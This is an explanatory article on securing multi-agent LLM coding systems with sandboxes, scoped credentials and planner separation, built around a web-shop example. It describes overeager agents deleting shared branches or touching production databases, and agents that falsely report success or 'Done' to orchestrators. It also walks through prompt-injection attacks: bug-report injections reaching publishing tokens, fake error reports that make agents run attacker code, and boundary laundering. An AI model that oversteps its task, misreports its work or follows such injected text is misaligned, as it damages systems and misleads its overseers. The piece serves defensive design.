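# Sandboxing multi-agent LLM systems: isolated runtimes, scoped credentials and review of changes before production

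## Agents that plan, agents that act, and what can go wrong

Sandboxing means running a program in an environment with limits enforced from outside the program. Web browsers sandbox the scripts on the pages they load. Software teams now do the same with groups of agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One agent plans the work, and others carry it out by running commands in a terminal, installing software and editing the code of a working business. A sandbox limits the damage the agents can do. Teams also restrict network traffic, issue narrow credentials (the keys and passwords a program presents to other systems) and check code before it reaches customers.

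### From a model to a group of agents

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program acts on that text. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) borrow the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools are ordinary programs that do things such as read a file, fetch a web page or run a terminal command.

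The harness is the program that drives the loop. It combines the task, standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text and sends that to the model. The model replies with more text, which may contain a tool call, a request in an agreed format to do something such as run the tests in a certain folder. The harness parses the request, runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

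So the model never touches the machine directly, and other software can refuse its requests. This arrangement also puts whatever the agent reads into the same text as its instructions. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted material in all four agents they examined. Those were general-purpose assistants, not coding agents, but coding agents run the same loop.

An orchestrator agent splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. A worker agent receives one part and acts on it, often with a terminal or access to the code. Each agent runs its own loop, though they may all use the same model.

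A harness can pause before a risky tool call and ask a person for approval, but this is a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of these prompts. When four agents are working at once, a human can't be relied on to read each command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on most Claude Code plans would start in a mode where model-based classifiers handle approvals.

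### The path of a code change

A repository holds a project's code and its history. Developers rarely edit the main copy directly and instead work on a branch, which is a separate line of development. A worker agent's workspace is the set of files it may change, usually a copy of the repository. A diff is the line-by-line difference between the current code and the proposed version. A pull request is a proposal to merge that diff into the main branch, with a page where reviewers can comment.

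Opening a pull request normally starts continuous integration (CI), an automated service that builds and tests each proposed change. CI tests the new code by running it on one of the company's machines, before anyone has approved it. After the checks and the review, someone merges the branch. Deployment then copies the result to production, the live system that customers use.

### A web shop and its bug reports

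For example, a web shop might have a public issue tracker, where anyone can report a fault. A customer writes that the checkout charges for delivery twice. An orchestrator divides the work among several workers. A reading worker summarizes the report, an editing worker finds the fault and changes the code in a terminal, and a testing worker runs the tests. Finally, a deployment job, an ordinary script with no model in it, releases the new version to the shop, which runs on a live customer database.

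Now suppose the team set all this up in an afternoon, on one machine, under a senior developer's account.

| Part | What the job requires | What else it could touch with no restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The report; messages to the workers | The key that pays for model use; records of other tasks |
| Reading worker | The text of one report | Private security reports; the tracker account, with power to edit or close issues; any web address |
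| Editing worker | A copy of the repository; a compiler | The developer's login keys; the main branch; the company's other repositories |
| Testing worker | The changed code; invented test data | Passwords in the machine's settings; internal services; the live database |
| Deployment job | The approved version; access to the web servers | Customers' names, addresses and orders; backups; the token for publishing any version at all |

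The problem is worse than the right-hand column shows, because on a shared account every part can reach everything in it. The reading worker, which handles text from strangers all day, could access the customer database with a single command.

### Four sources of harm

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material and the model follows text in it as if that text were an instruction. In the shop, anyone can put such text in a bug report.

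The makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used a setup close to the shop's. In December 2025 they added an automated job in which a model sorted incoming reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the model could run terminal commands. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the job had permission to read the code but not to change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the nightly release job, which held the tokens for publishing new versions. A stranger could therefore have used instructions in a report to reach those tokens through the cache.

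A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on January 1, 2026. The company acted when he made it public on February 9, but in its haste deleted the wrong token. On February 17 someone used the token it should have deleted to publish an altered release. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done but does not say that the token leaked this way. The blog grith.ai, quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), states as fact that it did. The company removed the sorting job and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials.

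For people who then installed Cline, the same incident was a case of compromised software. The altered release's install script put a second agent, OpenClaw, on their machines. Users downloaded the release about 4,000 times before the company withdrew it, according to the grith.ai post. Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the rest of the package matched the previous version, so the victims suffered less harm than they could have. An agent that installs a compromised package may have made no error of judgment, since the task may have required the package and the package's own code did the harm. Such code can now also reach agents through skills, which are add-ons that describe how to do a task and sometimes include their own programs. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 count by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found hundreds of malicious skills.

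The remaining two sources, honest mistakes and overeager actions, do not require an attacker. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands its environment, for example by treating a shared database as a private test copy. An overeager action is one the agent was permitted to take but the task did not call for. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted to restructure a production database. Some incidents could fit either category. In one of the company's examples, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it.

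Anthropic's list of threats does not include compromised software. It instead includes a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own, though the company said it was not seeing this in practice when it wrote the post. A boundary outside the model needs no separate provision for misalignment, because it works the same way whatever the model's goals are.

### Three older ideas

Most of the vocabulary for dealing with this predates language models by decades. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Applying it to the shop would remove the right-hand column of the table. The main reason they gave was that it limits the damage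 from "an accident or error", which matches two of the four sources above. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on one numbered issue saying that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else. Nobody can write this policy before the user makes the request, and the user's next request, such as a summary of the same issue, needs a different one. By then the agent has also read untrusted text, so it is a poor choice to set its own new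 permissions. This is easier in the shop, where workers have fixed roles and the team can set most limits per role. But the team can't know which files a bug will involve until someone has looked at it.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the engineers gave the compiler a license to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that folder, and the billing records were lost.

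A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own license, with no way to specify which one it meant to use for a given file. He also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until the engineers added the license. Agents in the shop can become unsafe in the same way, without anyone changing them. A reading worker that can only read is close to harmless. If it is given a token that can change code, perhaps so that it can attach a failing test to the report, every stranger with access to the issue tracker gains a possible route into the repository.

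"Blast radius" began as engineers' slang and became an established term without a founding paper. Kang (2025), in slides for Amazon Web Services, defines it as "the maximum impact that might be sustained" in a failure. For a group of agents, it is everything that could be damaged if one component misbehaves, regardless of how likely that is. It includes damage by indirect routes. Cline's sorting job could not change the code, but its blast radius still included the published product because of a shared cache. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, distinguishes reduction in space, by dividing a system into compartments, from reduction in time, by fast recovery. Cline had some of both. Its plugin for JetBrains editors had separate publishing credentials that were never exposed, and the altered release stayed up for about eight hours.

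### What a boundary decides and what the model decides

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, separates two subjects that are often conflated, model behavior and execution security. Research on prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) concerns what someone can make a model say or decide. Execution security concerns what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. Restricting which commands can run can prevent damage from a hijacked model, and also from a well-behaved model that issues a destructive command.

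The hacking contest Pwn2Own made the same distinction in its 2026 rules for coding agents. According to Rashidi, an entry had to exploit a real weakness in the agent to cross a security boundary, and just getting the model to produce bad output did not count. Contestants still succeeded against all three listed products (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor), so the boundaries themselves have bugs.

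Better model behavior reduces the risk of unauthorized actions but does not eliminate it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests. An attacker can keep trying until they find a request in the remaining 1%. They argue that the surrounding system should treat the model as untrusted and enforce fixed rules itself.

Suppose the shop's testing worker runs in a sandbox with no connection to the live database and no password for it. The worker then cannot follow an injected instruction to copy the customer table, run a cleanup script against the live database by mistake, or change live data in a well-meant attempt to repair a few damaged orders. A poisoned test package that searches the machine for database passwords finds none. The team does not have to predict which of these will happen or work out the model's intent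 afterwards. Anthropic reasons in a similar way about its classifiers, although a classifier, unlike a missing network connection, is a model and can misjudge.

All of this works only if the boundary forbids the action. Rashidi notes that a permission system determines whether a type of action is allowed, not whether a particular action should happen now. The editing worker needs permission to change the checkout code so that it can correct the delivery charge. The same permission lets it remove the check that stops customers from using an expired discount code, or add code that writes card numbers to a log file. The sandbox allows all three changes because each is an edit to a file in the workspace. A tighter permission would not help, since a worker that cannot edit the checkout code cannot fix the bug.

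## Separating the planner from the agents that act

The orchestrator decides which worker does what, so anyone who controls it can use every worker's permissions. Teams therefore try to separate it from the workers. This can mean separating processes, so that the orchestrator's harness runs in an environment where no code that an agent wrote or downloaded ever runs, or separating information, so that the orchestrator never reads text that an outsider could have written.

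A system can protect the orchestrator's files from the workers without keeping untrusted text out of the orchestrator's prompt, and vice versa. Suppose the web shop moves its orchestrator to its own server, but the reading worker still sends it a free-text summary of each bug report. Code in the editing worker's terminal can no longer touch the orchestrator's files, but a customer's words can still end up in its prompt. If everything instead stays on one machine and the orchestrator sees only report numbers, no customer's text reaches it, but a script in a test package runs under the same account and could overwrite the file where the harness stores the plan.

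### Separate processes in Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a hosted service on which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first version put everything in one container. When a container failed, its session was lost. To find out why a session had stalled, an engineer had to open a terminal inside a container that often held customer data. Model-generated code ran in the same container as the credentials.

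The current design separates the harness, the sandbox and the session, which is a log of everything that has happened. The harness can add to the log but not rewrite it. It calls the sandbox like any other tool, by sending a name and an input and getting a string back.

If a sandbox fails, the harness reports this to the model as a failed tool call. If the model retries the call, the harness starts a new sandbox from a standard recipe. If the harness fails, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

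The split also made the service respond sooner, because the harness no longer has to wait for a container before it calls the model. Anthropic reports that the median time to first token (the delay between accepting a task and producing the first output) fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile time by over 90%, but it gives no absolute times. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the sandbox now starts up while the model is working, and sessions that never run a tool skip it. A long coding task needs the sandbox anyway, so it presumably gains much less.

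None of this keeps information in the sandbox from reaching the model. The sandbox returns a string, which the harness can pass to the model. If an agent opens a malicious bug report in its sandbox, the report's text can reach the model unchanged.

### When the orchestrator believes a worker's report

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested attacks on systems built with three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at an attacker's web page, which contained text in the form of an error report. The agent that read the page passed this text on, the system responded as it would to a real error, and the attacker's program ran.

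The attack's success rate, averaged over the models, ranged from 45% to 64% depending on the orchestrator. One combination of model and orchestrator ran the program in every trial. Older prompt injection templates, tried on most of the same systems, worked at most 1% of the time.

The authors attribute the difference to what agents send each other. Besides content, such as the text of a page, agents exchange status information: error messages, progress updates and claims that a step is complete. An orchestrator uses status information to choose the next step, and the systems in the study accepted it without verification. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The reading agent could not run code, but the orchestrator accepted its reports and could order code to be run. Caution in the individual agents did not reliably help. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized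 the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the program.

These experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer models do far better against standard attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent benchmark and found that, with no special defense, none succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. They caution that the zero may only reflect which attacks the benchmark contains. Newer models are still vulnerable to a stronger attacker. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of everything one worker sent back, and 533 of 820 attacks succeeded against Magentic-One, an orchestrator with no defense of this kind, running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

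In these attacks, the orchestrator sent an ordinary command to a worker that had permission to carry it out. The attackers never broke into the orchestrator, so putting it in its own process would not have stopped them.

Orchestrators are also influenced by who a message appears to come from. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator can consult four subagents. One has a risky goal, such as following instructions from a poisoned add-on, and the other three stay loyal to the user. The harness shows the orchestrator a label for each subagent, such as whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and in some tasks the label is false.

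Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. When another subagent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average (48% to 100% across the 16 systems tested). When the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. A language model scored the results, and its scores agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of human experts on a sample. Of the three defenses tested, hiding the identity labels helped most consistently. Asking the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the harness returned enough evidence for it to do so.

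### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Separating information means that the planning model has to direct work on text it cannot see. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to do this with two models and an ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's request and can ask for tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The program, which he calls the controller, carries everything between them. In the shop, a request to summarize the newest bug report would go like this:

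1. The controller passes the developer's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the newest report. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the real text, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the developer sees the summary.

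An instruction hidden in the report can spoil the summary, but the quarantined model that reads it has no tools to misuse. Willison allows one exception to the rule that this model's output never reaches the privileged model. If the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and a single later feature that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

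Plan-then-execute is a simpler design. The model writes a complete list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the harness refuses any call that is not on the list. The model can then read the results of each call, because they cannot add a step, though they can still change the contents of a later one. For example, if the list includes a reply to the customer, text in the bug report cannot add a database export, but it may still change what the reply says.

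The dual-LLM pattern has the same gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model follows an instruction injected into the notes and returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

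### CaMeL: the plan as a program, the data with labels

The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it. A plan to answer a customer of the shop might look like this:

```
report  = read_report(4127)
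address = ask_quarantined("Find the customer's email address", report)
send_reply(to=address, text="We are looking into the problem.")
```

The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others takes on their labels, so `address` counts as untrusted because `report` does. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The shop's policy for `send_reply` could require that the address match the one in the customer's account. An injected address would then fail the check, even though sending a reply was part of the plan.

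The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email and banking and 35 goals for an attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL removed nearly all the attacks, with comparable performance on the tasks. That performance depends on good policies, and Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's statement that writing and maintaining them is a burden on users. Policies that refer doubtful cases to the user also bring back the approval prompts that people accept almost automatically.

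CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so a plan can run for an hour and then fail the check on its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check before any tool runs. Their system turns the plan into a map of every path the program could take and tests the map against rules about order, such as "no release before the tests". If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the planning model, which rewrites the plan. The map treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so the check can reject some safe plans.

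### Protected agents that infect each other

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a group of agents can be vulnerable even when each one runs CaMeL. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague, and the database contained an injected instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly followed their original plans, but the orchestrator's plan pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. An agent running CaMeL treats its user's request as trusted, and the notification agent's user was the orchestrator. The notification agent therefore wrote a new plan that included emailing the data to an outside address.

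The authors call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, if agents can use the result of one tool in a request to another. In every such hierarchy, there is some user request for which untrusted data shapes an agent's plan.

Their remedy is to split each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of named values, which that model can refer to but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they pass from one agent to another.

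The test split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran the attacks on five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. Every remaining success was a case of boundary laundering, and the two-part requests brought the rate to zero. The interpreter can still miss cases where untrusted text decides a condition in the program and a value set under that condition keeps its trusted label.

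On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models. These losses are much larger than "comparable performance" would suggest, though they were measured on a different benchmark and with several agents instead of one. Most failures occurred because a tool's result showed that the task needed one more action, which the finished plan did not allow for.

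### Kaer: changing the plan without reading the reason

Mallick and colleagues designed Kaer for tasks where the plan has to change along the way. Workers cannot send each other messages. The orchestrator runs the subtasks one at a time, stores each output and passes it only to the later subtasks that need it. The model that writes the plan never receives these outputs.

When a worker fails, it picks a reason from a fixed list, such as "information not found", "input artifact absent" or "capability not granted". The planner receives that reason and a standard list of suggested repairs, but no other text from the worker. The planner can change the unfinished part of the plan with seven operations, such as rerunning a subtask, giving it to another worker or inserting a new subtask. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if each worker's tools stay within what the user allowed and each output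 goes only to workers permitted to receive it.

The evaluation uses 14 tasks, each written to contain a surprise. In some, a tool breaks. In others, the necessary steps, or the location or format of the data, become clear only during the run. One worker was then made malicious and given 14 different goals. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. ControlValve is an earlier defense that fixes the permitted sequence of agents, and the rules for their instructions, before the task starts.

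| System | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed | When a tool or agent fails | When the steps are unknown | When the data's location or form is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% | 92% | 44% | 55% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% | 74.3% | 96% | 64% | 60% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% | 48% | 44% | 75% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% | 96% | 80% | 100% |

The second row is the most informative because it differs from the first in only one respect. Letting the planning model read a failed worker's explanation raised the number of successful attacks from 63 to 199. It also raised the completion rate by ten points, although with GPT-5.6 Terra the free-text version completed slightly fewer tasks than Kaer. Each system made only 70 attempts at the tasks without an attacker, so small differences in completion mean little.

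### Does the separation protect the system?

The argument for separating the planner is roughly as follows. An outsider can influence the planner only through text it reads or code that runs beside it. The planner reads no text from outsiders, and none of their code runs beside it. Since the planner alone decides what the workers do, an outsider cannot decide this.

It is hard to keep all outside text from the orchestrator, because it can arrive in reports, error messages, identity labels, values pasted into instructions, or a customer's email that a developer copies into a request. Keeping outside code away from the orchestrator is easier, and a design like Managed Agents does this.

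The claim that the orchestrator alone decides what workers do is the weakest part, at least for coding, because a worker with a terminal chooses its own commands. Many of the attacks that still succeeded against Kaer exploited this. In these attacks, a malicious worker reported success and put an instruction in its output. Without any change to the plan, the orchestrator passed that output to the next worker, which followed the instruction using its own permissions. CaMeL avoids the problem by giving no tools to the model that reads untrusted text, but a model without tools can't run a compiler, read the error and try again.

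Even when all of this holds and an outsider cannot add a step, outside data can still decide which of the planned branches the program takes. If the shop's plan is to refund the customer when the report describes a double charge and otherwise to ask for more details, a stranger can trigger the refund by describing a double charge.

Separation can also make honest mistakes harder to catch. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw workers that could not find data for the requested machine or dates return data for similar ones instead. The orchestrator's program was already complete when the reply came, so it carried on. Kaer had the same problem when a malicious worker skipped its job and answered "Done". With GPT-5.6 Sol, this attack succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer and never against Magentic-One, which reads every reply.

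Mallick and colleagues recovered much of this loss by having a second model compare each output with its instruction. That model reads untrusted text, but it can only accept the output or choose a reason from the fixed list, so an attacker who fools it can do no more than a malicious worker already could. Against a worker that always reported success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6% to 96.8%.

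The hardest case is a task whose plan must depend on what a worker reads. Suppose a bug report says that checkout stopped working after the shop's payment company changed its interface. The editing worker needs the company's new documentation, but nobody knew that when the orchestrator wrote the plan. In CaMeL, the program either has a branch for this or fails. In Kaer, the worker can report that information is missing, and the planning model can add a search for it, but the worker can't specify where to look. In the table, Kaer's completion rate is about the same as the undefended system's when a tool breaks and the repair is to try again or use another worker, but far lower when the repair depends on a fact discovered during the run.

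I don't think better engineering will remove this drawback entirely, because a planner that can act on anything a worker reports can also act on false information. A team can choose which facts the planner receives from workers and ask a person to supply the rest. A developer could provide the address of the payment company's documentation in a few seconds.

### Coordination is not authorization

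Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, objects to any reliance on orchestration. Orchestrators arrange how agents reason and in what order they work, and they produce proposals for action. Fatmi argues that checking a proposal in advance cannot replace deciding at the moment of execution whether that particular action may happen. He proposes a mandatory checkpoint between agents and tools that puts each request into a standard form, compares it with the policy and the current state of the system, and refuses it if anything is missing or broken.

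Fatmi, whose company makes such a checkpoint, tested it on a single workstation with tools built to reject any request that lacked the checkpoint's approval. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. This shows that the mechanism works when every tool enforces this rule, but getting them all to do so is the difficult part in a real company.

The objection holds for a system that only checks plans. If the shop's orchestrator assigns the reading worker no terminal, but the terminal accepts commands from anyone on the machine, the assignment has no effect. But a team can check plans and also enforce limits on each tool call, as the better designs already do. CaMeL's interpreter applies its policies at each call, and those policies check the call's arguments. In Kaer, every call goes through a gateway, which forwards it only if it comes from the worker whose turn it is and the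 current subtask includes that tool. The gateway does not check arguments, so it would let a worker with database access delete the wrong table.

The plan also makes the checkpoint more useful. A fixed policy might have to let the testing worker use the terminal at any time, but a checkpoint that tracks the current step can refuse that request while the reading worker is still sorting reports.

### What the shop's reading worker may return

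The shop's reading worker handles text from strangers, so it should answer the orchestrator with a few fields, each limited to a fixed set of values. The harness checks each value and discards anything else.

| Field | Permitted values | What a false value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of report | Fault, feature request, question, possible security problem | Send the report to the wrong queue |
| Part of the shop | Checkout, search, accounts, delivery, other | Start the editing worker in the wrong place |
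| Steps to reproduce the fault | Present, absent | Cause or prevent a request for more details |
| Outcome | Complete, text unreadable, no category fits | Cause a retry, or send the report to a person |

There are 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 120 possible answers. An attacker who completely controls the reading worker can only choose among these, and the team can work out beforehand what the orchestrator would do with each. The harness fills in the report's number and the worker's name because it already has both and the worker could falsify them.

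A field can have a strict format and still be unsafe. Web addresses, file paths and package names are all structured, but an attacker can choose from endless values, each of which sends a worker to a different place. A field that identifies an earlier report as a duplicate, by its number, is a borderline case. The harness can check that the earlier report exists, but a false match could hide a real complaint, so the field should only suggest a duplicate to a person and never close anything. A severity rating is acceptable if it only affects the order of the queue and can't let a change skip review, because every attacker will choose the highest rating.

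The orchestrator's prompt never includes the reading worker's free-text summary, and workers cannot send each other instructions. The orchestrator writes each instruction, for example "find and fix the fault in report 4127", and the harness attaches the report as a separate file labeled as coming from the public. When the editing worker finishes, the harness takes the test results from the program that ran the tests, not from the worker's claim that they passed.

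The shop's editing worker still has to read untrusted text. "Fault, checkout, steps present" is not enough to fix a bug, so the worker has to open the customer's report in the same loop where it runs commands. The label on the file may make the model more careful, but it can't prevent the model from following an instruction in the report. If that happens, the attacker controls the editing worker but not the orchestrator, and so can't use the orchestrator to direct the other workers. The damage then depends on what the editing worker's own commands can reach.

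## Isolated runtimes: what each kind of sandbox confines

If instructions in a bug report hijack the shop's editing worker, the worker can run any command its machine will accept. A sandbox limits what those commands can do, and the operating system or a layer beneath it enforces the limits while each command runs.

People often confuse a sandbox with three weaker controls, because all of them can forbid the same action.

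| Control | What enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, such as "do not touch the live database" | The model | While the model chooses its next step |
| Permission prompt | A person | Before a command starts |
| Command filter | The harness, which compares the command's text with a list of rules | Before a command starts |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine | While the command runs, including every program it starts |

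If the testing worker asks to run the shop's tests, both a person and a filter would approve the two-word command. But the tests load dozens of packages, and one of those might search the home folder for login keys, which the command's text doesn't reveal. Anthropic draws the same distinction for Claude Code, whose permission rules check the text of a command before it runs, while its sandbox still confines the command if it does more than its name suggests. Hostile code can also get around filters that forbid a program by name, either by renaming the program or by doing the same work itself, as Wang and Zheng point out in *Sandlock* (2026).

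A sandbox can also replace many permission prompts, because a command that can't do much harm doesn't need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use, but doesn't give the number of users or the period covered. The figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, and a team whose commands often need new network addresses would presumably see a smaller drop.

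### Four kinds of sandbox

A program opens files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The four common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in what handles these calls.

| Kind | What answers system calls | What must be free of serious flaws | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | The host's kernel, with extra checks | The host's kernel and the rules | About 5 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
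| Container | The host's kernel, with a restricted view of the machine | The host's kernel and the container's configuration | About a quarter of a second (Docker) |
| User-space kernel | A program that imitates a kernel | That program, then the part of the host's kernel it relies on | About 200 ms (gVisor) |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel inside the virtual machine | The software that runs the virtual machine | Under 125 ms (Firecracker) |

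These times are not strictly comparable. Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock and Docker on one workstation, but they list times for bubblewrap and gVisor without describing a test. The Firecracker figure comes from Anthropic's deployment guide.

One kind of sandbox sets rules on a process. On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex use the built-in Seatbelt. The harness starts a command with a profile of what the command may read, write and connect to, and the kernel refuses the rest. Linux has no single equivalent, so tools combine several features. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the system, in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. Landlock restricts which folders and network ports a process may use. Seccomp blocks whole types of system call. A basic seccomp filter can't tell one file name from another, because the call contains only the name's address in memory, so seccomp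 works best alongside the other two.

**Containers.** A container combines several kernel features with its own set of files. Namespaces give it a separate view of the filesystem, the running processes and the network. Control groups, or cgroups, limit the memory, processor time and number of processes it can use.

Bubblewrap relies on namespaces too, so the difference between a container and a process sandbox is partly one of packaging. In practice, the files each starts with matter more. A container starts with the files in its image, a stored template of the software it needs, and the team adds folders from the host. A process sandbox often starts with access to the developer's whole machine, and the team then restricts it. If the team forgets about a folder of old database backups, code in the process sandbox may be able to read it, but code in the container can't.

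**User-space kernels.** gVisor sits between a container and the host's kernel. It runs as an ordinary program and answers most of the container's system calls itself. According to Anthropic, an attacker with a working exploit for the Linux kernel would first have to exploit gVisor, and even then would have only limited access to the real kernel. The extra step slows down system calls, which matters for coding agents because building software means opening and reading thousands of small files. Wang and Zheng add that some build tools depend on details of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly.

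**MicroVMs.** A virtual machine runs a complete operating system under a hypervisor, a program that uses processor features to isolate it from the host. A microVM is a stripped-down version that boots quickly. An attacker who exploits a flaw in its kernel can take control of the virtual machine, but needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards, to reach the host. Firecracker leaves out most of those devices, and each machine uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because so much depends on the quality of the hypervisor and device code.

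Teams can put one kind of sandbox inside another, but the two may interfere. Inside an ordinary container, bubblewrap often can't set up its own view of the system. Anthropic offers a setting that works around this but warns that it "considerably weakens security", so it should only be used where the outer container already isolates the agent. When a container interferes with Codex's own sandbox, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends switching that sandbox off and relying on the container. It adds that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the credentials for Codex.

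### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for a developer's own machine, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and often has no administrator rights. They separate rules that can be set in advance from decisions that depend on what the program does. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, such as which folders a command may write to, through Landlock and seccomp without further help from Sandlock.

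A supervisor outside the sandbox makes the remaining decisions. When a command tries to connect to a host, for example, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the policy and makes the connection on the command's behalf. The kernel never rereads the address from the command's memory, because another part of the command could have changed it after the check.

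The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through. In the shop, installing packages requires the network but running the tests doesn't, so Sandlock can cut off the network once the test program starts. It can also hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the harness accepts or discards them.

In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The Redis database handled 75,200 writes a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, while Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate. The overhead was larger for supervised network traffic, where a local round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, though that hardly matters next to a model call that takes a tenth of a second or longer.

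The authors also checked ten actions that the rules should allow or refuse, and all ten came out as intended. This shows that the rules work as written, but it doesn't show that they would withstand a determined attacker. The developers also ran the evaluation themselves, and Wang works for the company behind Sandlock.

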